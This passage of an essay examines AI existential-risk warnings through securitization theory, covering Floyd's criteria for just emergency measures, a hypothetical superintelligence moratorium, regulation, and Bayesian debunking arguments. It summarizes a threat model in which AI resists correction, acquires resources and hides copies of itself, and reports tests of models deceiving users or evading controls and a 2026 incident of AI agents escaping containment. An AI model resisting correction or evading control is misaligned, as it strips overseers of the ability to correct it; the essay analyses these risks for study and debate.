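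Cremer and Kemp expect governments to abuse such recommendations. They call the tendency to meet a crisis with emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex", and their main example is the American response to nuclear weapons. The danger of sudden war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch an attack. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. That correlation is suggestive, but a government may use more powers because a disaster is going badly in ways the statistics don't capture.

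Their remedy is to submit proposals to citizens' assemblies and then to a wider public. They argue that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones, and that voters are unlikely to accept a catastrophe that could kill them. Yet they acknowledge a common complaint that citizens are too afraid of genetically modified crops and nuclear power, so public caution can be misplaced. Democracies also built nuclear arsenals, and their voters continued to elect governments that maintained those arsenals.

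Cremer and Kemp fear emergency powers but are open to halting technologies. They ask why researchers in the field accept halting dangerous work on viruses but rarely suggest halting work on AI. As evidence that restraint can work, they cite the 1976 convention against weather warfare, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply lines in Vietnam and seems to have curtailed further research. They argue that a ban would be simpler than adjusting the speed of many technologies at once, and less dangerous than mass surveillance. Their criticism therefore concerns who authorizes a measure, and even a strict moratorium could satisfy it if the public had approved.

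### When an emergency measure might be just

An emergency measure can be wrong even if the public approves of it. Rita Floyd, the critic who wanted to drop the audience from securitization theory, has tried to work out what makes such a measure right. Her *Symposium introduction* summarizes the theory of just securitization from her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*. She adapted it from the just war tradition, in which philosophers and theologians have argued for centuries about when people may start a war, how they may fight it and how they should end it.

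Floyd uses "securitization" more narrowly than the Copenhagen School, to mean cases in which somebody actually takes emergency measures. ISRF, a foundation that gave her a fellowship, describes these measures on its page *The Duty to Secure* as "threat-specific, often liberty defying, rigorously enforced and sometimes forcible". Floyd has eleven criteria.

| Stage | Criterion | What Floyd requires |
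|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | A real and sufficiently probable threat to the survival or essential character of people, a political or social order, an ecosystem or another species |
| Starting | Just referent | The thing under threat serves basic human needs; human beings qualify in their own right |
| Starting | Right intention | The actors sincerely mean to protect what they said they would protect |
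| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good of that protection is greater than the expected harm |
| Starting | Chance of success | Emergency measures are more likely to work than less harmful alternatives |
| Conduct | Proportionality | The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat |
| Conduct | Necessity | The measures are effective, do as little harm as possible, and harm the referent object less than giving them up would |
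| Conduct | Discrimination | Those who carry them out respect a limited number of human rights |
| Ending | Timing | The measures end when the threat is over, or immediately if they were unjust |
| Ending | Action | Officials announce the end publicly, where possible, and stop the measures and the security language |
| Ending | Long-term aim | They repair the damage, so that the emergency does not return |

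Suppose the United States, China and most other countries agree on a treaty that bans training superintelligence. Under it, chip makers must register every large shipment, inspectors can enter a data centre without a court order, and governments can keep dangerous research secret. As a last resort, members can disable a data centre in a country that refuses to join. Parliaments could ratify the treaty in the normal way, but the searches, secrecy and sabotage would need a special justification.

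Floyd holds that "only real threats" give a just reason for breaking rules in this way, so a sincere but mistaken belief in the danger is not enough. If superintelligence would almost certainly stay under control, the moratorium fails this criterion and cannot be justified by meeting the others. Her summary gives no number for a "sufficiently high" probability, so two people who agree that the chance of disaster is 2% could still disagree about what that permits. The disaster need not be extinction. A permanent loss of self-government would also count, because it would destroy the essential character of a political order. Floyd includes threats that people cause by accident, so the companies need not intend harm.

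The requirement of a just referent is the easiest criterion to meet, since human beings have value in themselves. A moratorium to protect a future civilization of digital minds would be much harder to defend, because in Floyd's theory everything other than human beings has value only insofar as it serves human needs.

Right intention depends on what governments do. A leading country that stopped its own laboratories first and let foreign inspectors in would give good evidence that it was sincere. If it kept a secret military project, or used inspections to copy a rival's methods, the moratorium would be unjust even if the danger were real.

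Whether the moratorium is proportionate depends on how likely extinction is and how much the moratorium would reduce that chance. Suppose, for illustration, that enforcement carries a 1% chance of a war that kills 100 million people, and that the moratorium delays medicines that would have saved 10 million. The expected loss is 11 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the moratorium must lower the chance of extinction by about 0.14 percentage points to offset that loss. If the chance of extinction is 10% and the moratorium removes a tenth of it, the expected gain is 80 million lives, far more than the expected loss, so the moratorium is proportionate. If the chance is 0.1%, removing all of it would save only 8 million lives in expectation, so the moratorium is disproportionate. Supporters could not add the jobs it might save, because Floyd counts only the protection that was the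 reason for acting.

Jessica Wolfendale, a philosopher who replied to Floyd in the same symposium, worried that the chance-of-success criterion would forbid resistance by people too weak to win. Floyd answered that emergency measures need only have better prospects than milder ones. A moratorium with a 30% chance of working would therefore pass if licensing had a 10% chance, but fail if licensing had a 50% chance. Which policy is more likely to work depends on whether developers can learn to control such systems by testing them, and on how easily someone could train one in secret.

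The conduct criteria would change the proposal. Inspectors could look for forbidden training runs but could not use their access to hunt for dissidents or trade secrets, and the ban could not extend to harmless AI. The necessity criterion would require governments to register chips rather than censor research if registration worked as well. It would also make the sabotage clause very hard to justify when the target has nuclear weapons, because an attack that started a nuclear war would endanger the humanity it was meant to protect. The discrimination criterion would rule out locking up researchers without trial or bombing a building full of technicians.

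Ending the moratorium might be the hardest part. The knowledge of how to build a dangerous system would remain, so governments could claim indefinitely that the threat did too. They would need to agree in advance on the conditions for ending it. One possibility comes from the 2025 statement on superintelligence, whose signatories would lift the prohibition after broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Governments would then have to announce the end publicly, and the inspectors would lose their special powers the same day. To repair the damage, members might pay countries that had lost industries, or share the first benefits with those that had joined in good faith.

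Floyd has accepted that perhaps no real case would meet her standard. Ian Loader, a criminologist, argues that, in practice, officials in an emergency say there is no time and are unlikely to work through a philosopher's list of criteria. They may also deny that they are securitizing anything. His point about time applies less to superintelligence than to a terrorist attack, because people have argued about superintelligence for years and could apply the criteria before a crisis.

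The lawyer Fiona de Londras identifies a gap in Floyd's theory that matters more for a moratorium. The theory covers only exceptional measures, and Floyd agrees that it does not deal with permanent controls. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which permanently obliged all member states to change their criminal law on terrorist financing and left national parliaments little choice. A moratorium on AI could take the same form.

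### Government by ordinary rules

Wæver would usually prefer not to treat an issue as an emergency. Floyd quotes his view that every securitization has "inevitable negative effects", including fewer choices and more power for a small elite. For AI, desecuritization would mean leaving decisions to legislators, regulators and courts. Loader argues that this option deserves more attention than Floyd gives it. If ordinary institutions can deal with a danger, people have less reason to support those who promise to suspend the rules.

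Ordinary rules can be strict, as they are for medicines and aircraft. A poisonous medicine killed about a hundred Americans in 1937, and since 1938 manufacturers have had to show the government that a new drug is safe before they sell it. An aircraft maker needs official approval of a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Under similar rules, a company would have to present evidence that it could control a very capable AI system before training it. An agency could refuse permission, and the company could appeal to a court.

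Normal politics can respond quickly to a danger if the law already gives regulators the power to act. The common objection that it is too slow applies to writing new laws. Legislators took three years over the EU's AI Act, and AI models changed enormously in that time. But when a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the model within days, under powers they already had. American regulators kept it grounded until November 2020. A legislature could likewise give an AI regulator the power to stop a training run at once and require a judge to review the order soon afterwards.

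The aviation example also shows weaknesses in the model. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people, and they had earlier relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the approval work. An AI regulator would depend on companies' knowledge in the same way. A drug trial can begin with a few volunteers and a small dose, but there may be no similarly limited way to test a system that can escape human control, and regulators could not learn from a first serious failure if it killed everyone.

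In her 2024 chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd distinguishes between when emergency measures become permissible and when they become a duty. They become a duty only after governments have tried milder measures that could plausibly work, and these have failed. Trying milder measures first produces evidence about what works, and it may reduce the danger enough to make emergency measures unnecessary. She makes an exception when it is already too late to experiment. For example, a government under attack from ballistic missiles does not have to attempt diplomacy before shooting them down.

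Governments have hardly begun to try milder measures for AI. Few have required a licence for training the most capable systems, so nobody can yet say that licensing has failed. This is a good reason to start with ordinary regulation and to write the power to halt a training run into law before anyone needs it. The case for emergency measures would be much stronger if licensing proved unworkable, or if researchers found that dangerous systems could pass every test while hiding their abilities. Some failures so far have come early enough to learn from. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was serious, but people survived it, studied it and could change the rules afterwards.

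## Does the analysis show whether the threat is real?

A researcher can study any warning that AI threatens human survival as a securitizing move, whether or not the warning is true. Securitization theorists have mostly known this, but they disagree about what follows from it.

In *Video Interview Barry Buzan*, which Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada had put online by late 2006, Buzan said he studied how other people come to treat something as a threat, or fail to, and had not spent his career identifying objective threats. Societies can be paranoid and see threats that don't exist, or complacent and miss real ones.

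Buzan's example of complacency was asteroids. Astronomers know roughly how often rocks of various sizes hit the Earth, and engineers could do something about them. Buzan thought at the time that a person was more likely to die from an asteroid impact than in a plane crash. Industry, space enthusiasts and environmentalists all had reasons to support a programme, and Hollywood had already made films about impacts. Yet nobody had securitized asteroids, and Buzan said he did not know why.

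People can fear a danger that doesn't exist or dismiss one that does. Words like "paranoid" and "complacent" describe these errors, and they only make sense if a danger's existence doesn't depend on what people believe.

| | People accepted the warning | People mostly ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | A German attack on Britain, 1940 | A pandemic of a respiratory disease, 2019 |
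| The danger was not real | Iraq's stockpiles of banned weapons, 2003 | The end of the world, December 2012 |

A study of speeches and audiences can show whether an issue has been securitized, but finding out whether the threat is real requires investigating the danger itself.

### Three views of objective threats

The Copenhagen authors usually set aside the question of whether a threat is real. In their 1998 book, they wrote that no theory of security had yet supplied an objective measure of danger, so they could not check a security claim against one. They noted that even a foreign tank is not hostile in itself, since it may belong to a peacekeeping force. In 1995, Wæver had written that security is "not of interest as a sign that refers to something more real". On a careful reading, he was describing what he wanted to study, without claiming that nothing more real exists.

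Similarly, a historian of religion can explain how belief in a miracle spread through medieval France without deciding whether the miracle happened. Her method is sound as long as she does not claim that her explanation disproves the miracle.

Some writers go further and hold that no threat exists apart from its construction. E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security* summarizes the Copenhagen view as being that existential threats are social constructs and "not found in things". It also quotes Wæver's later remark that "securityness" is "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". The two statements do not fit together well, because if security is a way of handling threats, there must be something to handle.

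The confusion comes from the word "threat", which can mean either a danger or the status that people give to a danger. *‘Securitization’ revisited* is about this status when it attributes the "security-ness" of an issue to the dealings between an actor and an audience. A minister's speech about a virus can help give it that status without making the virus deadly.

*An Analytical Survey of Critical Security Studies*, a conference paper, describes a related mistake among post-structuralists, scholars who study how language shapes what counts as true. Some of them acknowledge that nobody can finally settle competing claims about a danger, then refuse to make any claims at all. The paper calls this an "unsustainable leap of reasoning", but it still recommends a modified post-structuralism over a return to measuring military strength.

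The founders' own language contributed to the confusion. *Identity and Security: Buzan and the Copenhagen School*, a review of their early work on society and identity, criticizes their slippery wording and finds that they wanted "a foot in each camp". They mostly treated identity as a solid object that others could threaten, but in some passages they treated it as something people keep making.

Realists about danger, however, hold that some threats exist whatever anyone says. Balzacq took this view in "The Three Faces of Securitization" (2005), where he separated institutional threats from "brute" ones. The philosopher John Searle had made a similar distinction between institutional and brute facts. A banknote is worth ten dollars only because people accept it, but it weighs a gram regardless. For Balzacq, a typhoon is a brute threat. Describing it differently will not change what it does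 to a coastal town, although it may change how many people leave in time.

Heikki Patomäki, a Finnish political theorist, made the realist case in *Absenting the Absence of Future Dangers and Structural Transformations in Securitization Theory* (2015). He objected that the theory has no proper place for future dangers that may be real, or for the deep social changes that could cause or prevent them. His objection also applies to the founders' own politics. When Wæver warns that securitization narrows debate and strengthens elites, he is predicting a harm that he expects readers to take as real.

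Realism is the right view of dangers. Whether uncontrolled AI would kill people does not depend on what anyone calls it. A person can accept this and still reasonably set aside the question of whether the threat is real when studying why one parliament listened to a warning and another did not. Floyd's ethics of emergency measures also depends on realism, because she allows such measures only against real threats.

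AI does differ from a typhoon in one respect. People build it, so what they say about it can influence which systems exist.

### Framing and falsehood

Critics of AI warnings usually only imply that a warning is false because it is a securitizing move. An article describes the fearful language, the famous signatories and the interests behind them, and a reader concludes that the danger is smaller than it seemed.

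Studying how leaders talk about a threat is a poor way to find out whether it is real. Iraq is the best example for those who think otherwise. *‘Securitization’ revisited* opens with George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein had banned weapons ready for use. Iraq had no such stockpiles, but the world learned this from inspectors who searched the country, not from scholars who studied Bush's speeches. President Kennedy's speech to Americans in October 1962 about Soviet missiles in Cuba was equally grave, and those missiles were there, as aerial photographs had shown.

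The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the support for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical structures, but chemists tested this one and found it roughly right.

A critic can use the origins of a belief to challenge the grounds for holding it. Most people believe what they do about AI because somebody told them, and a warning is no evidence of danger if the speaker would have given it whether or not it was true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce illustrates it with a pill that makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who discovers they were once slipped the pill should stop trusting that belief, but should not conclude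 that Napoleon won.

### A warning in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a debunking argument can achieve. If *D* means that the danger is real and *W* means that experts warn of it, then

P(*D* | *W*) = P(*W* | *D*) × P(*D*) ÷ [P(*W* | *D*) × P(*D*) + P(*W* | not *D*) × P(not *D*)].

Suppose, using invented numbers, a person thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is catastrophically dangerous before she hears any warning. She also thinks experts would warn of a real danger 90% of the time and of an imaginary one 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 would be dangerous, and experts would warn about 90 of them. They would also warn about 270 of the 900 harmless ones. She would hear 360 warnings, of which 90, or 25%, would be true. A warning should therefore raise her estimate from 10% to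 25%.

Now suppose a critic convinces her that the experts need publicity so badly that they would warn 90% of the time whether or not the threat was real. They would then issue 90 true warnings and 810 false ones, and her estimate would return to 10%, where it was before she heard the warning. It would fall no lower, because such a warning is not evidence for or against the threat.

To push her estimate below 10%, the critic would have to show that experts are *more* likely to give the warning when it is false. This could happen if a company would hide a real danger for fear of lawsuits but boast about an imaginary one because it makes the product sound powerful. If the chance of a warning were 60% for a real danger and 90% for an imaginary one, hearing it should lower her estimate to about 7%. The critic therefore needs evidence about what the company would do in each case, beyond proof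 that it has something to gain from a warning.

Partial suspicion has a smaller effect. If she thinks the experts are equally likely to be honest in the original sense or to warn whether or not the threat is real, the chance of a false warning is 60%, and her estimate is about 14%.

Debunking can weaken the evidence more when it shows that several experts relied on one expert's judgment. Three independent experts, each as reliable as in the first example, would raise her estimate from 10% to 75%. If two of them only signed what the third had written, her estimate should rise only to 25%. The hundreds of signatures on the 2023 extinction statement are therefore weaker evidence than hundreds of separate investigations would be. They are stronger evidence than a single investigation, since many signatories had studied the subject themselves, but nobody knows how much stronger.

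A reader who has heard about dangerous machines all her life may have taken even her initial 10% from films and headlines. If so, debunking undermines her starting figure as well, so the effect is larger than the arithmetic indicates. She then has to look for a better starting point, and she cannot assume that it is zero.

### Would they have warned anyway?

Whether the debunking argument works for AI depends on who is speaking. The case against company heads rests on their commercial interests, which other speakers may not share. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, recall that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticize the company freely. The theory that people warn about AI to promote their employer does not explain his case very well. He might have other motives, such as a wish for attention, but a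 critic would have to show that he does.

People who change their minds are useful evidence, because someone who would give a warning regardless of the facts should have given it all along. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, saying people would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, although he was thinking mainly of people who would misuse it. His warning followed a real change in the technology, but also changes in fashion and in his own business interests, so his case alone proves little. A researcher could collect dozens of such cases and check whether they cluster after new test results or after new investments.

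Securitization studies rarely include this kind of work. They document what speakers said, to whom and with what effect, but the debunking argument requires evidence of what the same speakers would have said about a harmless technology.

### Evidence that does not depend on the speaker

In February 2025 astronomers estimated about a 3% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032. Within a week, new observations had brought the estimate close to zero. The astronomers, their institutions and their interest in research money were the same on both dates. The estimate changed because they had measured the orbit better.

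AI has no orbit to measure, but it does have evidence that people can examine without trusting whoever gives the warning. One kind is technical argument. Swoboda and colleagues summarize the usual case for losing control of AI in five steps:

- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.
- Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running and to acquire resources, since it cannot achieve the goal if someone switches it off.
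- A system that can improve itself may become better at doing so, and its abilities may then grow very fast.
- When people notice that its goal is wrong and try to correct it, the system will resist.
- By then it may be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so the resistance will succeed.

Anyone can dispute a step. The third, for example, is a conjecture, and progress may be slow enough for people to correct mistakes. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the case uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its supporters need a broad sense, which should include thinking about goals, to conclude that machines will outdo people at everything, but a narrow sense, which covers only choosing means, to conclude that a superintelligent machine could pursue a foolish goal. If this objection is right, it would lower the probability of disaster, because it concerns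 the machines and not the people who talk about them.

Experiments are another kind of evidence. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than known ones. They did not make the chemicals, so the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software but did not test how easily someone could carry out a chemical attack. Laboratories now also test whether models deceive their users or evade controls. Company staff carry out many of these tests, so believing the results again depends partly on trusting the speaker, but outsiders can repeat a test if they have access to the model.

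Incidents are a third kind of evidence, and several occurred in 2026. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a separate company with its own systems and staff, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word that it happened. Such incidents show that current systems can escape containment, but not that a future system could defeat every attempt to stop it. In the Hugging Face case, people did stop the agents.

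In the invented example, suppose a test result is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A person who has dismissed the experts' warning as worthless and returned to a 10% estimate of the danger should raise that estimate to about 36% when she sees the result. Showing that the experts wanted publicity does not change the factor of five.

### Where the disagreement lies

Studies of public argument can help identify which evidence matters. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to analyze what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models extracted each conclusion with its supporting premises and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

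On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired conclusions from opposite sides and removed pairs in which both came from the same speaker. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the remaining pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. The arguments over existential risk and jobs were mainly about causes and forecasts. The argument over relationships depended more on values and definitions, such as whether comfort from an artificial companion counts as companionship.

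The example for existential risk is a disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies, with personal AI assistants filtering out manipulation much as spam filters stop junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanently controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine.

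Koçak and colleagues did not judge who was right, and podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts. About three quarters of the conclusions also rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to supply. Even so, their result suggests that the dispute is largely about how the world works. An analyst who treats it only as rival framings would miss that better evidence could settle some of it, such as evidence on whether safety methods that work for one generation of AI models still work for the next.

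### How the sceptics' arguments fare

Many sceptics write for newspapers and magazines and do not set out every step of their reasoning. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three of their most popular arguments with explicit premises and found that each falls short. They do not claim that any one critic holds all of these premises. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. His employer, like anyone else's, is a reason to check the paper's arguments carefully but not to reject them.

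Critics who make the distraction argument claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. They say it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and makes companies and politicians focus on the future. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the critics have not shown that this talk causes these effects. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT can explain both the funding and the alarm about extinction. They add that politicians kept dealing with present harms. In September 2024, for example, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

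Their reply is fair, but a lack of evidence for distraction is weaker than evidence against it, and they concede that some distraction is possible. Newsom has also since signed a law on catastrophic risk, which makes him a less useful example, though it does not show that he neglected anything else.

The distraction argument would not show whether the danger is real, even if all its premises were true. Its conclusion is about how people should divide their attention. A hospital can neglect today's patients because its managers are preparing for an epidemic, and the epidemic may still be coming. The argument counts against the danger only if the reader assumes that anything that distracts from present problems cannot be real.

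According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness, greed or malice, and because people have good reasons to reduce those anyway, they need not spend much on studying rogue superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may not know which weaknesses to correct until they have studied the disaster. Safety engineers at a nuclear plant, for instance, have to work out how a meltdown would unfold before they know which operator errors matter most. The argument also risks becoming trivial. If careless delegation and poor coordination both count as frailty, nearly every accident in history was due to frailty, and saying so gives no guidance.

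A defender of the argument agrees with those who warn about AI that it could cause a catastrophe, and disagrees only about how. Their views are closer than either side tends to notice.

The checkpoints argument comes closest to denying the danger. Its supporters say that humanity would have to pass several points at which it could stop. Steven Pinker says that people can deal with a doomsday computer by not building one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its power and chips, so it would want to preserve humanity, as people want to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would remove that dependence.

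Swoboda and colleagues think that any checkpoint after superintelligence arrives would come too late. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply is weaker than it looks because they define superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in almost every field, including persuasion and planning, so it wins every contest they describe more or less by definition. Sceptics can answer that systems will arrive with uneven abilities, and that people will have practised on weaker ones.

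The reply about earlier checkpoints is better. To stop in time, people would have to recognize a dangerous system before building it and agree not to build it. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and methods for looking inside one can produce plausible but wrong explanations. As for agreement, the paper points out that no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. Companies did pause some training in 2026, but only after something had gone wrong.

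None of this establishes that AI will cause a catastrophe. When an argument against a danger fails, the danger's probability still depends on the other evidence. Swoboda and colleagues also chose popular arguments, and two of the three have little bearing on the probability. A sceptic who wants to show that catastrophe is less likely would do better to challenge one of the five steps, as Müller and Cannon did.

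### What framing can change

The critics are right that wording affects what people believe about a danger. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within the year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first question also covered floods caused by Californian earthquakes. A detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

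Arguments for AI catastrophe are often detailed stories, and small changes in how convincing each step sounds can add up to a large change in the reader's estimate. If a reader gives each of five steps a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of about 8%. At 80% a step, it is about 33%. A skilful writer could probably move a reader that far without offering any new evidence. A hostile writer can lower the estimate by dividing the story into more steps and inviting the reader to doubt each one. Disaster might also come by a route nobody has described, in which case multiplying the probabilities in a single story gives too low a figure for the overall risk.

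Framing also affects which dangers people study. If foundations pay for research on extinction, researchers will produce more papers about it, and readers may take the number of papers as a sign of how likely extinction is. In the podcast interviews, existential risk came up in 209 conclusions, jobs in 120 and human relationships in 98. The host chose the guests and the questions, so these figures reflect his interests and theirs and don't measure which of the three will do the most harm.

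The most serious effect of a warning about AI could be to increase the danger it describes, if governments respond by racing to build the technology first. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar process, in which a false rumour that a sound bank is failing leads customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails that day. An editorial in *Nature* made this complaint about AI warnings in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings had increased investment. Government documents that mention winning a race are better evidence for a link, though they usually give China, not extinction, as the reason to hurry.

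If the critics are right that frightened governments will race to build unsafe AI systems, that race makes the danger larger. Their complaint is a good reason to word warnings carefully, but not to disbelieve the warnings.

A warning can also seem false to later critics because people acted on it and prevented the disaster.

### Warnings that fail

A threat can also be real when its audience ignores the warning. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of experts convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill tens of millions of people. Most governments did little. In the theory's terms, the move failed, and within months Covid-19 was spreading. An audience may reject a warning because the speaker is dull, the remedy is expensive or an election is near, but none of these reasons changes how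 dangerous the threat is. The American refusal of new controls on AI in 2026 is therefore not evidence that AI is safe.

People who study warnings sometimes lose sight of this because they have already decided which dangers are real. *‘Securitization’ revisited* mentions that sociologists were studying how societies construct social problems well before anyone spoke of securitization. Two of them, Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch, found that their colleagues repeatedly drew the boundary between real conditions and mere claims wherever it suited their argument. They named this trick "ontological gerrymandering" in a 1985 article.

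In one of their examples, a sociologist notes that officials once called marijuana addictive and later did not. He argues that the drug itself had not changed, so social forces must explain the change in its reputation. But he treats the officials' statements as constructions and his own statement about the drug as fact, without giving evidence for it. His explanation would fail if chemists had learned something new about marijuana in the meantime.

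Critics of AI warnings apply the analysis selectively when they describe extinction as a narrative and discrimination or surveillance as "real harms". They may well be right about the difference, because present harms have victims, court cases and statistics. But that distinction is based on evidence, so they should also assess the evidence about future systems instead of dismissing it as more narrative.

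Sears treated security as something that states construct through competing stories, but he assumed that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI really do threaten humanity. His theory depends on that assumption. If advanced AI turned out to be easy to control, the great powers would have been right to refuse to treat it as a threat to everyone, and Sears would have been wrong to count their refusal as a failure. He could cite Hiroshima and studies of nuclear winter as evidence of the nuclear threat, but when he finished in 2022, he had to rely mostly on what experts expected from AI.
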